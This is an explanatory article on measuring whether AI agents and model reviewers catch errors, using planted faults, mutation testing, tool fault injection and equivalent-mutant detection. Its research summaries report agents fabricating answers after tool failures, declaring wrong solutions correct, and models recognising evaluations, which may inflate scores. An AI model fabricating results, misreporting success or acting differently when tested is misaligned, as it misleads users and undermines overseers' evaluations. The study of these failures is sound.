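# Measuring whether AI agents catch errors in their own work by planting faults

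## What it means for an agent to check its own work, and why faults are planted

Planting faults measures how well a checker finds errors. An experimenter takes work that appears to be correct, puts a known error into it, gives it to the checker, and records whether the checker finds the error. The checker may be a person, a test suite, a program or an AI model. Software engineers have used the method on their own tests since the 1970s. Researchers now apply it to AI agents because agents have begun to check their own work before handing it over, and a user often has only the agent's report that the checks passed.

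An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps and decides when it has finished. Its output, called the artifact, may be a program, a report, a diagram, or the record of the agent's own run. Self-verification is any checking the agent does on the artifact before it declares the task done.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to write a start-up script for a web service. The script should try the service's database once a second until it responds, then print a message and launch a command. The agent writes the script, including a few lines that split the database address into its parts. Before finishing, it tries an address with an explicit port number and gets an error from the database software saying that no database called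 "db:5432" exists. The lines that split the address had mistaken the host and port for the database's name. The agent replaces those lines, checks again and reports success.

### What a pass is worth

If the agent had tried only a simpler address, the script might well have worked, and the agent would have reported success in the same words with the bug still in place. A check can pass because the work is right or because the check would miss that particular error. Some checks leave little room for doubt, but most artifacts have no such check. In another of the runs that Luo and colleagues print, the agent writes a mathematical proof in Coq, a language whose compiler rejects invalid proofs. A clean compile there is close to conclusive, as long as the agent hasn't changed the theorem itself.

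Four things can happen when a checker looks at an artifact.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Artifact is faulty** | caught error | missed error |
| **Artifact is correct** | false alarm | correct pass |

The catch rate, or recall, is the share of faulty artifacts that the checker flags (caught errors divided by caught plus missed errors). The false alarm rate is the share of correct artifacts that the checker flags (false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct passes). Computing either rate requires knowing which artifacts are faulty, but a user sees only which ones the checker flagged.

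Luo and colleagues ran ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. Language models read the recordings and marked when each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on the result. The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, but they caught only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions they passed were correct.

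That second figure can be roughly derived from the counts. On average, 32 of every 100 first solutions were right and 68 were wrong. The agents caught about 42 of the wrong ones and passed the other 26. They also passed about 29 of the right ones, so about 29 of the 55 solutions they passed were right.

When an agent passes its own work, the chance that the work is correct depends on how good it was to begin with as well as on the checking. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, caught 70% of its own wrong solutions, while the much stronger GPT-5.5 caught 50%. But the solutions GPT-5.5 passed were right 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5 got 49% of its first solutions right and Qwen3.5-9B got 12%. The catch rates don't show that the small model is the better checker, because each model checked its own mistakes, and a stronger model's mistakes are plausibly harder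 to spot.

In principle, planting faults avoids both difficulties. The experimenter can give every checker the same faults, regardless of the checker's own skill at the task. The experimenter also knows where each fault is without needing an official grader, which usually does not exist for a report or a diagram.

### Mutation testing

The idea is best developed in software testing. Suppose a three-line program computes the delivery charge for an order. Orders of 50 euros or more ship free, and shipping costs 5 euros for all others.

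```python
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    return 5
```

Suppose the programmer has written two tests, one checking that an order of 80 ships free and the other that an order of 20 costs 5 to ship. The program passes both. To find out whether the tests are any good, a tester makes copies of the program with one small change in each. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and the unchanged program is its clean parent. The rule for making the change, such as "replace one comparison with another", is called a mutation operator.

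Changing `>=` to `<` produces a mutant that charges 5 euros for the order of 80. The first test fails, and testers say it has killed the mutant. Changing the 5 in the last line to 0 makes the order of 20 free, so the second test kills that mutant. But changing `>=` to `>` affects only an order of exactly 50, so both tests still pass and the mutant survives. The tests have killed two of the three mutants, for a mutation score of 0.67. A third test, on an order of exactly 50, would raise the score to 1. The two original tests already ran every line of the program, so checking only which lines they ran would not have shown that a test was missing.

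The general formula is

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants),

where an equivalent mutant is a change that turns out to break nothing, as `> 49` would in place of `>= 50` if all prices were in whole euros.

Jia and Harman (2011), in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a paper that Richard Lipton wrote as a student in 1971. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) first published it, in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They presented it to working programmers and conjectured that tests which uncover simple errors will often uncover complex ones too. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) stated the logic more exactly in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Let P be the program, D the set of test inputs, and Φ (phi) the set of programs close to P. Then P must give the right answer on every input in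 D, and for every program Q in Φ that behaves differently from P, D must contain some input x for which Q(x) ≠ P(x). Testing therefore works by eliminating alternatives. I know of no better account of what a pass can mean. A pass rules out the faults that the tester thought to list and gives no information about the rest.

The programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed something similar for people at the start of the 1970s. Someone would hide known errors in a programmer's code, and the rate at which the programmer found them would be used to estimate the rate at which they found unknown ones. Weinberg borrowed the practice from air-defence radar rooms, where artificial aircraft on the screens kept operators alert and showed how many they were catching.

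### Fault injection

In mutation testing, an experimenter gives a changed artifact to a checker, whereas in fault injection the experimenter makes something fail while a system is running and watches how the system copes. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recounts how engineers began by emulating hardware faults in processors and memory, later disturbed the messages between online services, and now introduce controlled failures into live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. Mutation testing and fault injection overlap, since one way to make a component fail is to mutate its code, but their aims differ. *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* (Natella, Winter and colleagues, 2018) explains that mutation testing assesses whether test cases trigger the buggy statements, while fault injection assesses whether the whole system tolerates a faulty part.

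With agents, the part that fails is usually a tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, all now at least a generation old, on 24 multi-step tasks and interfered with one tool call in each faulty run. The tool returned either an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of the runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs without an injected fault. Some of those reports were justified, because the simulated environments produce genuine errors, but the 26.8% rate still makes the 58.8% much less impressive.

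### When the checker is a language model

Classical mutation testing doesn't need a false alarm rate because the tests must pass on the original program before they are run on any mutants, which excludes tests that reject correct work. There is no such guarantee that a language model will accept correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met their written requirements, and the models rejected many programs labelled correct. Farrag (2026) calculated in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* that this rejection rate averaged 60.7% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

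Farrag repeated the study with six newer models and got 20.3% under the original scoring. Part of the remaining problem came from the answer key. One benchmark's released test code defined its checks but never ran them, and 79 programs that had passed an audit of the labels turned out to contain defects. In an analysis with corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. Some of the apparent false alarms had therefore been real catches, so anyone who plants faults also needs to check that the original programs are correct. Low rates are not universal, however. Farrag cites a benchmark of hardware designs on which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

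A language model also answers in prose, which somebody then has to interpret. Even a yes or no can be hard to extract. Farrag compared two programs for extracting the verdict from an answer, and they disagreed in 28 cases. Another model that read those answers agreed with one program 13 times and the other 11 times, and found 4 answers unclear. It is harder still to tell whether the checker found the planted fault or only objected to something else in the faulty artifact. Farrag gave this job to model judges, which saw the correct and buggy versions side by side and found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. As some evidence that the judges were reliable, they had also rejected all 30 explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame a correct line. In Kraishan's study, a human and a model agreed only moderately on whether an agent had ignored an anomaly, acknowledged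 it or explained it away (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed more, at 0.69, on the simpler question of whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The checker may also recognise that it is being tested. While searching a long text for a sentence that its testers had planted, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked that the sentence might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which retells the episode, tested whether twelve models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study scored highest in its family.

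It is less clear how much this affects behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test, but it also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A model that identifies a task as a likely test may search harder for planted faults than it would for errors in ordinary use, so its catch rate would overstate how well it normally checks its work.

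Farrag's reviewers let through only about 1% of the buggy programs, while the agents in Luo and colleagues' study missed nearly four in ten of their own wrong solutions. The two studies differ in almost every way, including the length of the tasks and whose work the models were checking, so the gap has no single explanation. Still, a benchmark made only of short programs with planted bugs would have made checking look nearly solved. Can planted faults support a rigorous benchmark of checking, with a score that users can rely on to decide how much to trust a given agent when it passes a piece of work?

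## How faults are planted in documents, code and agent runs

A catch rate depends on the faults as much as on the checker, so anyone who relies on one needs to know how the experimenter made the faults. Suppose an agent has to summarise a file that records bicycle hires in three districts of a city. The task requires it to compare the districts, mention any gaps in the data and claim nothing that the file doesn't support. The agent writes:

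> Riders made 11,000 trips in May, 10% more than the 10,000 in April. Harbour grew fastest, from 2,500 to 3,000 trips (20%), followed by North, from 4,000 to 4,600 (15%). South fell from 3,500 to 3,400, but its counters were offline on 30 and 31 May, so the real number was probably higher.

This report meets the requirements. An experimenter can make it faulty by altering something, deleting something or adding something.

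The obvious alteration is to change Harbour's 3,000 trips to 3,300. That change alone is a poor fault because a checker could catch it by arithmetic, without opening the file: growth from 2,500 to 3,300 isn't 20%, and the districts no longer add up to 11,000. If the experimenter also changes the 20% to 32%, the 11,000 to 11,300 and the 10% to 13%, the report is consistent again, and the checker has to recount from the file.

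To plant a fault by deletion, the experimenter might end the last sentence after "3,400". Everything left in the report is true. To notice the fault, a checker must learn from the file that the counters were offline and remember that the task asked for gaps in the data to be reported. Without that request, the shorter report would arguably contain no fault.

To plant an addition, the experimenter might write that a new waterfront cycle lane caused the rise in Harbour. Nothing in the file contradicts this claim, and it may be true. To catch the fault, the checker has to look for evidence of a cause and notice that the file records only trips.

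### From a sound artifact to a recorded fault

Larger benchmarks follow roughly the same steps. The experimenter picks a clean original and a place in it to plant the fault, makes the change, updates the rest of the artifact to match, removes traces of the edit, and records what changed.

The original document has to be sound, so Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2025. Peer review is some evidence of soundness, though weak. The team used only papers first posted online after January 2025, so that the models under test were less likely to have seen the originals in training. A model that remembers the original can spot a change without understanding it. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Imitation* that a model with web access could spot the change even more easily, by downloading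 the original and comparing the two.

Where a fault is planted strongly affects how often it is caught. Teo and colleagues first had a model rewrite paragraphs around randomly chosen sentences so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. Some contradictions landed on a claim in the abstract and others on a minor implementation detail, and a simple count would have treated them as equal. The researchers therefore had a model convert each paper into a graph of claims, evidence and methods, and measured how many links separated each item from one of the paper's main claims. They then planted one contradiction at each distance, each in its own copy of the paper, for a total of 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers. Their own reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, and catch rates generally fell with distance for every system they tested. The same checker would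 therefore score much lower on a benchmark of peripheral faults than on one of central faults.

Xi and colleagues had a model list each paper's main falsifiable claims and then write an error that would undermine one of them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a program to scan each paper for equations, proofs, claims and descriptions of experiments, and to mark which kinds of error each passage could contain. A model then chose among these passages. Its choices differed only modestly from random ones, mainly in that it chose longer equations more often.

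For Xi and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error in a paper about groups of reviewers who bid to review one another's submissions. The paper scored each pairing of reviewer and submission at half their text similarity, and a bid doubled that score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid added 0.1 instead. At a similarity of 0.52, the average in one of the datasets, a bid now raised the score from 0.26 to 0.36 rather than to 0.52. The paper still reported that colluders could get up to 30% of the papers they wanted, which is hard to believe with so small a bonus. No sentence contradicts the one next to it, so a reader has to work out that the method as described would probably not have produced the results.

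An error like this may need edits in several places, and Xi and colleagues let the model make them. An edit confined to one passage often fits poorly with the text around it, so a checker can see where to look. Human raters judged that 34% of 50 sampled contradictions from Teo and colleagues' benchmark didn't fit the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. But edits can also be too thorough. If every figure in the bicycle report were changed to match the altered trip count, nobody could catch the error without the data file. Xi and colleagues' instructions therefore required that a reader be able to identify each error from the text alone.

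Researchers use both models and ordinary programs to remove signs that an error was planted. In Xi and colleagues' pipeline, a fresh copy of the model that wrote the error checked that the new text did not explicitly mention a mistake or repeat a limitation already acknowledged in the paper. A program then searched the paper's source for the original passage and replaced it only if it found a match of at least 90%, because models sometimes misquote the passage they are editing. Nguyen and colleagues also discarded edits that overlapped, broke the formatting or looked like typos.

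The record should contain the original text, the new text, an explanation, and any other passages that the error affects. In the bidding example, a checker might reasonably flag the 30% result without mentioning the formula, so Xi and colleagues listed both as correct locations. Their scoring accepted an answer if it overlapped enough with any listed passage or if a judge model accepted it. Grok 4 got credit for this error because the sixth passage on its list of suspect passages was the altered formula. The judge model had rejected the answer, so the credit came from overlap alone, which doesn't show that Grok 4 identified what was wrong with the formula. Nguyen and colleagues were stricter and required the checker to quote the right passage and give an explanation that matched the recorded one. Keeping the original also makes direct comparison possible, and *Tampered ML* (2026) uses tampered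 versions of research material in pairwise comparisons.

### Rules, models and people as fault writers

Rules such as "replace one comparison with another" are easy to apply and repeat, and they leave a record of each change, but most of the faults they produce are useless. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based tool called mutmut on 164 short Python problems, each with about eight basic tests and a far larger hidden set. The tool made 2,841 altered programs, or mutants. Of these, 1,063 didn't run properly, 1,473 failed a basic test, and 179 passed every test, both basic and hidden. Only 126, or 4.4%, exposed a gap in the basic tests by passing them and failing a hidden one, which is what a tester wants from a mutant.

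The researchers then asked language models to write one subtle bug for each problem. Every prompt told the model to get past the basic tests, but only some prompts showed those tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models, succeeded on 12.2% of the problems when it couldn't see the tests and on 87.8% when it could. On a second set of 378 problems, its rate rose from 23.0% to 79.1%. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, went from 5.5% to 31.7% on the first set.

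Seeing the tests changed where the models put their bugs more than how subtle the bugs were. The median successful mutant failed roughly 10 to 30% of the hidden tests whether or not the model had seen them, and the experiments didn't show a clear difference in subtlety between the models' bugs and mutmut's. The model also doesn't need to read the tests in advance to succeed. When Kiele and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro why an attempt had failed and let it try up to twice more, it reached a success rate of 83.5% without seeing the tests.

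Mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant but 54 seconds per useful mutant, while GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, given the tests, took about 30 seconds per attempt and 37 per useful mutant. Although only 4.4% of mutmut's mutants were useful, that came to 126, not far behind the 144 that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced with one attempt per problem. The main advantage of using the model is that the tester doesn't have to sort through mutmut's 2,715 other mutants.

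When the fault writer sees the tests, the useful mutants that result are by definition ones the basic tests miss. These mutants help find gaps in the tests, but they don't help estimate how many bugs the tests would normally catch. Similarly, if an experimenter shows the fault writer an agent's checklist, the agent's catch rate would be close to its worst case.

Models also write faults that a short list of rules would not contain. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, built a system that searches 130,000 real bugs for one in similar code and shows it to the model as an example. Given a bug that confused a chart's row edges with its column edges, the model changed a line in another program so that it counted columns instead of rows, a mistake a programmer could easily make. But some of the mutants that models write are wasted. In two earlier model-based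 tools, 11% and 22% of the mutants failed to compile and 13 to 14% were duplicates. In Wang and colleagues' system, 10% failed to compile and 4% were duplicates.

In documents, rules can be used to change a number, a sign or a unit, but they can't be used to write a plausible bad argument. Nguyen and colleagues found that the simple edits were harder to catch. Their strongest reviewer was GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, a program that takes the model through a paper passage by passage with a running summary. It caught 85.2% of planted flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits, such as flipped signs and changed indices. Some of the missed edits may not have been real errors. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. The doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims.

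Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model asked to write faults may tend to produce mistakes that models notice. The catch rate would then overstate how well AI reviewers do on the errors that experts care about. Using several models to write the faults helps to reveal differences between them. Xi and colleagues used two, and all five models they tested had more trouble locating GPT-5's errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, though this may be because GPT-5 filtered out its own easy errors more strictly.

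People can plant exactly the fault they have in mind and know which mistakes matter in their field, but they are slow. In an earlier study cited by Xi and colleagues, Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah wrote just 13 short papers by hand, each with one deliberate error. AI developers can afford to hire programmers to insert bugs on a larger scale. Most researchers can't, so they have a model write the faults and then check a sample themselves.

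### Making the faults hard enough

The most common mistake is planting faults that are too obvious. *SoundnessBench* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added targeted methodological flaws to 100 sound research proposals. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions, but it still wasn't critical enough of proposals with subtler flaws that had not been planted. A test with such obvious faults can show that a model reads the methods section, but it can't distinguish a good checker from a mediocre one.

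Xi and colleagues filtered out planted errors that were too easy to find. Two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 13,179 errors. A fresh copy of each model then judged whether its errors were too easy. GPT-5 rejected about four in five of its own, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about one in six. The researchers then gave each altered paper back to the model that had written the error, told it that an error was present, and discarded the errors it found, which removed about half of those remaining. After dropping papers that no longer compiled and keeping one error per paper, they had 713 pairs of paper and error. They checked 118 errors by hand and judged 110 valid.

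Each model could then name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best, with a list that included the planted error 39.1% of the time, but its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's list included the error 19.8% of the time. The filter had removed the errors that the writing model could find itself, so these figures don't show how often models catch errors in general.

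Those were 2025 models, and newer ones score higher on similar tasks. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of Nguyen and colleagues' planted errors from a single prompt and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), it caught 63.9% of 180 errors in machine-learning papers in a free-form review and 81.1% in a structured one. Models have surely improved, but the benchmarks differ too much to show by how much. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, didn't filter out errors that a model could already find, and their best reviewer, which wasn't limited to ten guesses, made about 19 comments per paper.

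Deleting text is another way to make faults harder to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, worked with Claude to plant 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 kinds of error. The errors in the first version were so basic that the models caught them easily. Litvak made better ones by deleting text, such as a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

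On the final version, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst system, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed the details of a paper's preregistration (a public plan filed before the study) and its statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged either omission.

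*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) found the same contrast in a reviewing system built on GPT-4o, now an old model. The system caught 86 to 91% of the flaws that the researchers had written into the text, but only 45% of those they had made by deleting something. It answered "unknown" on the deletions it missed, which is a much smaller failure than approving the text and might have earned partial credit under a different scoring rule.

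It makes sense that deletions are hard to catch, because a checker can notice a missing sentence only if it already expects it. Deletions are also more debatable as faults. A psychology paper without a preregistration statement, for example, may describe a study that nobody preregistered. Litvak acknowledges spot-checking the errors rather than verifying all 100 by hand. Litvak also didn't assess the systems' other comments, and GPT-5.5 made 512 comments while catching its 71 errors.

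### Faults injected while an agent works

When an experimenter injects a fault during a run, it is hard to find a clean version for comparison, because two runs of the same agent differ even without a fault. The nearest equivalent is a matched run with the same settings and no fault. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use such pairs to trace how an error spreads through a team of agents. They give the error either to one agent or to all agents that share an input.

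*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) is the most detailed study of faulty tools. It introduces a testbed called RetryRealistic, which gives an agent eight tools to read files, write files, list folders, check whether a file exists, run shell commands, query a database, make web requests to a local server and use a calculator. The files and databases are real, so an agent that lacks permission to open a file gets an error from the operating system. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route to it in case a tool fails.

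Each task specifies a tool call, and the fault occurs the first time the agent makes it. Three of the nine fault types are temporary, so a second attempt works half the time. The other six persist through every retry. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on every suitable combination of task and fault, three times each, for 2,100 faulted runs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known answer. It counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted wrong or unsupported values, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

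The smallest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, got 18.9% of its runs right and fabricated in 25.9%. DeepSeek-V4 got 67.6% right and fabricated in 5.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 62.9%, but fabricated in 19.0% of its runs, more than three times DeepSeek-V4's rate. Llama-3.1-70B fabricated about as often as Haiku, in 18.7% of its runs, but got only 33.0% right. The kind of fault made a larger difference than the choice of agent.

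| Fault | If the agent retries | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
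| Command exits with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In a partial-data fault, the tool returns truncated but plausible data and gives no sign of a problem. In one run the agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing and correctly summed the rows it had, but the answer would mislead a reader just as badly as an invented one.

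Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned content affected fabrication by sabotaging the same call each time and varying only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice wrong values less often than error messages.

Some of the faults had no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the sabotaged call. The partial-data fault occurred in 307 of its 324 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the tool had only one row to return. Kaynar and colleagues kept all these runs in their results, which probably makes partial data look less harmful than it was. The 38.3% fabrication rate for partial data corresponds to 124 answers. If all of them came from the 223 runs in which the data changed, the rate in those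 runs was about 56%. But some agents would presumably have given wrong answers without any fault. The researchers also did 360 runs without faults but don't report how many ended in fabrication, so it is hard to say how much of any figure in the table is due to the faults.

Faults that produce an explicit error also need care. Agents recovered from denied permissions in only 6.6% of runs, partly because the testbed stopped them from changing the permissions themselves. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%.

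Kaynar and colleagues considered whether agents fabricate out of desperation after repeated failures, and the runs suggest they don't. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. Part of this difference arises because partial data doesn't fail visibly, so the agent has no visibly failing call to retry. Stronger evidence is that when a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents mostly took the first result and continued, repeating the call at most once in 91% of runs.

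Removing the reasoning that agents did before acting raised overall fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% but hardly changed the share of correct answers. Telling agents never to make up values lowered fabrication to 13.7% but didn't reduce it when the data was partial, presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a second model that steps in after an error and uses code to check whether the figures in the final answer appear in the tools' output or follow from it. The monitor cut fabrication to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because no error had appeared. Its check would also pass a total computed from half the rows, since that total follows from the rows the tool returned. Catching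 such a total would take a separate count of how many rows there should have been.

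## Changes that turn out not to be faults

In 84 of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, the sabotage did not change the data that the tool returned, so the agent had no fault to notice. With any artifact, an experimenter can similarly record a change as a fault when the changed version still meets every requirement. Such a version is called an equivalent mutant.

This Python function finds the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

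```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best: best = n
    return best
```

Changing `>` to `>=` makes the function sometimes replace `best` with an equal number, which doesn't affect the result, so no test can tell the two versions apart. If the function instead returned the position of the largest number, and that number appeared more than once, the original would return its first position and the changed version its last. That difference would be a fault only if the task specified which position to return.

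Classical mutation testing counts a mutant as equivalent only if it behaves exactly like the original. A checker that compares work with a list of requirements needs a broader definition, since a change in behaviour that no requirement forbids isn't a fault either. Even exact equivalence depends on which behaviour counts. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) excludes tests that measure time, so it would count a mutant as equivalent if it gives the right answer but takes ten times as long. That would be wrong for a program with a speed requirement.

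Prose has equivalent mutants too. The bicycle report ended by saying that South's counters were offline on 30 and 31 May, "so the real number was probably higher". Suppose an experimenter asks a model to plant a fault by removing a caveat, and the model deletes only the quoted words. The report still mentions the gap in the data, which is all the task required. A checker would be right to pass this version, but the benchmark will record a missed error.

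### How harmless changes distort the score

Suppose an experimenter makes 100 changes, of which 20 are harmless, and counts all 100 as faults.

| Checker | Real faults flagged (of 80) | Harmless changes flagged (of 20) | Raw score | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 72 | 0 | 72% | 90% |
| Hasty | 64 | 12 | 76% | 80% |
| Flags everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The careful checker finds more real faults than the hasty one and raises no false alarms, yet it gets the lowest raw score of the three. The checker that flags everything gets a perfect score, even though its output doesn't help anyone tell real faults from harmless changes.

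The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the share of real faults that a checker flags, *f* the share of harmless changes that it flags, and *e* the share of all changes that are harmless. Then

raw score = (1 − *e*) × *c* + *e* × *f*,

which is lower than the true catch rate by *e* × (*c* − *f*). The careful checker loses 18 points and the hasty one only 4, because the hasty checker's false alarms count as catches.

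This can't happen with a classical test suite. Its tests pass on the original program, so they also pass on an equivalent mutant, which behaves the same way, and *f* is always zero. Equivalent mutants can lower a test suite's raw score, in this example to 80% at best, but they can never raise it. Software testers have therefore mostly worried about wasted effort and scores that never reach 100%. When the checker is a language model, harmless changes can also cause the wrong checker to rank first.

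### Why no procedure can find them all

The obvious remedy is to write a program that takes an original and a mutant and decides whether they are equivalent. Budd and Angluin (1982), in *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing*, are the usual reference for the result that no such program can work in every case. The reason comes down to the halting problem. Consider a function that runs some other program on some data and then returns 0:

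```python
def f():
    run(program, data)
    return 0
```

Suppose a program runs another program and then returns 0, while its mutant returns 1 instead. If the other program eventually stops, the original and the mutant return different values, so they aren't equivalent. If it runs forever, neither returns anything, so they are equivalent. A procedure that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

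The proof rules out only a method that works for every program. Many particular cases are easy, such as the `largest` function above. One input on which the two versions give different answers proves that a mutant is a real change, but even a thousand inputs on which they agree don't prove that it is equivalent. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) points out that a tester who can't kill a mutant doesn't know whether it is equivalent or merely "stubborn", meaning that a test could catch it but is very hard to find. This uncertainty matters because stubborn mutants are among the most valuable for measuring a checker, while equivalent ones are worthless.

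### Detecting equivalent mutants in code

People can judge mutants one at a time, but this is slow and they make mistakes. Kushigian and colleagues spent over 160 hours labelling 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects, about five minutes each. In a 1980 experiment cited by Kintis and colleagues, testers judged about 80% of cases correctly. They mistook an equivalent mutant for a real change in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 8%.

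The simplest automatic method, which Kintis and colleagues call Trivial Compiler Equivalence, is to compile the original program and the mutant and compare the compiled code. An optimising compiler discards work that can't affect the output, so a harmless change to the source sometimes produces identical compiled code. Identical code proves that the mutant is equivalent, but different code doesn't prove that it isn't, since different code can do the same thing. In their tests, the method found about 30% of known equivalent mutants in C and 54% in Java.

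On Kushigian and colleagues' Java mutants, two versions of the same method found only 3% and 5% of the equivalents, probably in part because the two studies used different mutation operators. Kushigian and colleagues had examined why their 215 equivalent mutants were harmless. A change is detectable only if its code runs, it alters the program's internal state, and the altered state affects the output. Only 2% of the equivalents were in code that never ran. Another 67% ran without altering the state, and 31% altered it in a way that never reached the output. Many followed common patterns, such as a change to a starting value that the program overwrites before using it. The researchers wrote ten rules for such patterns and found 29% of the equivalents, leaving about two thirds that neither the rules nor the compilers could find.

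Language models can consider cases that no fixed rule covers. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 models using 3,302 pairs of original and mutant code in Java and 1,088 in C. They trained some models on half the pairs and tested all 13 on the other half. Their main measure was the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers and averages the results, so a method can't score well by always giving the more common answer. The best trained models scored 87% on Java and 92% on C. The score for comparing compiled code was at most 51% on Java and 10% on C, but the researchers counted any pair that didn't compile as a wrong answer.

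A 2023 version of GPT-4, asked directly and without training for the task, scored only 54% on Java and 19% on C. It probably answered "not equivalent" most of the time, which may explain both scores. A program that always gave that answer would have scored 46% on Java, where most of the mutants were real changes, and 14% on C, where most were equivalent. Current models would surely do better. The trained models' scores may be too high, because the researchers split the mutants at random, so the models had trained on other mutants of the same programs.

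Shu and colleagues also sorted 129 of the trained models' mistakes by cause. In 37 cases the model misinterpreted an operator that changes a variable as a side effect. For example, one mutant subtracted 1 from a distance just before the program rounded it to a whole number, and the model classified the two versions as equivalent. In 33 cases the model was wrong about which values a comparison covers, and in 32 it missed a limit that earlier lines had placed on a variable. An experimenter who relies on such a model should expect to lose more real faults of some kinds than of others.

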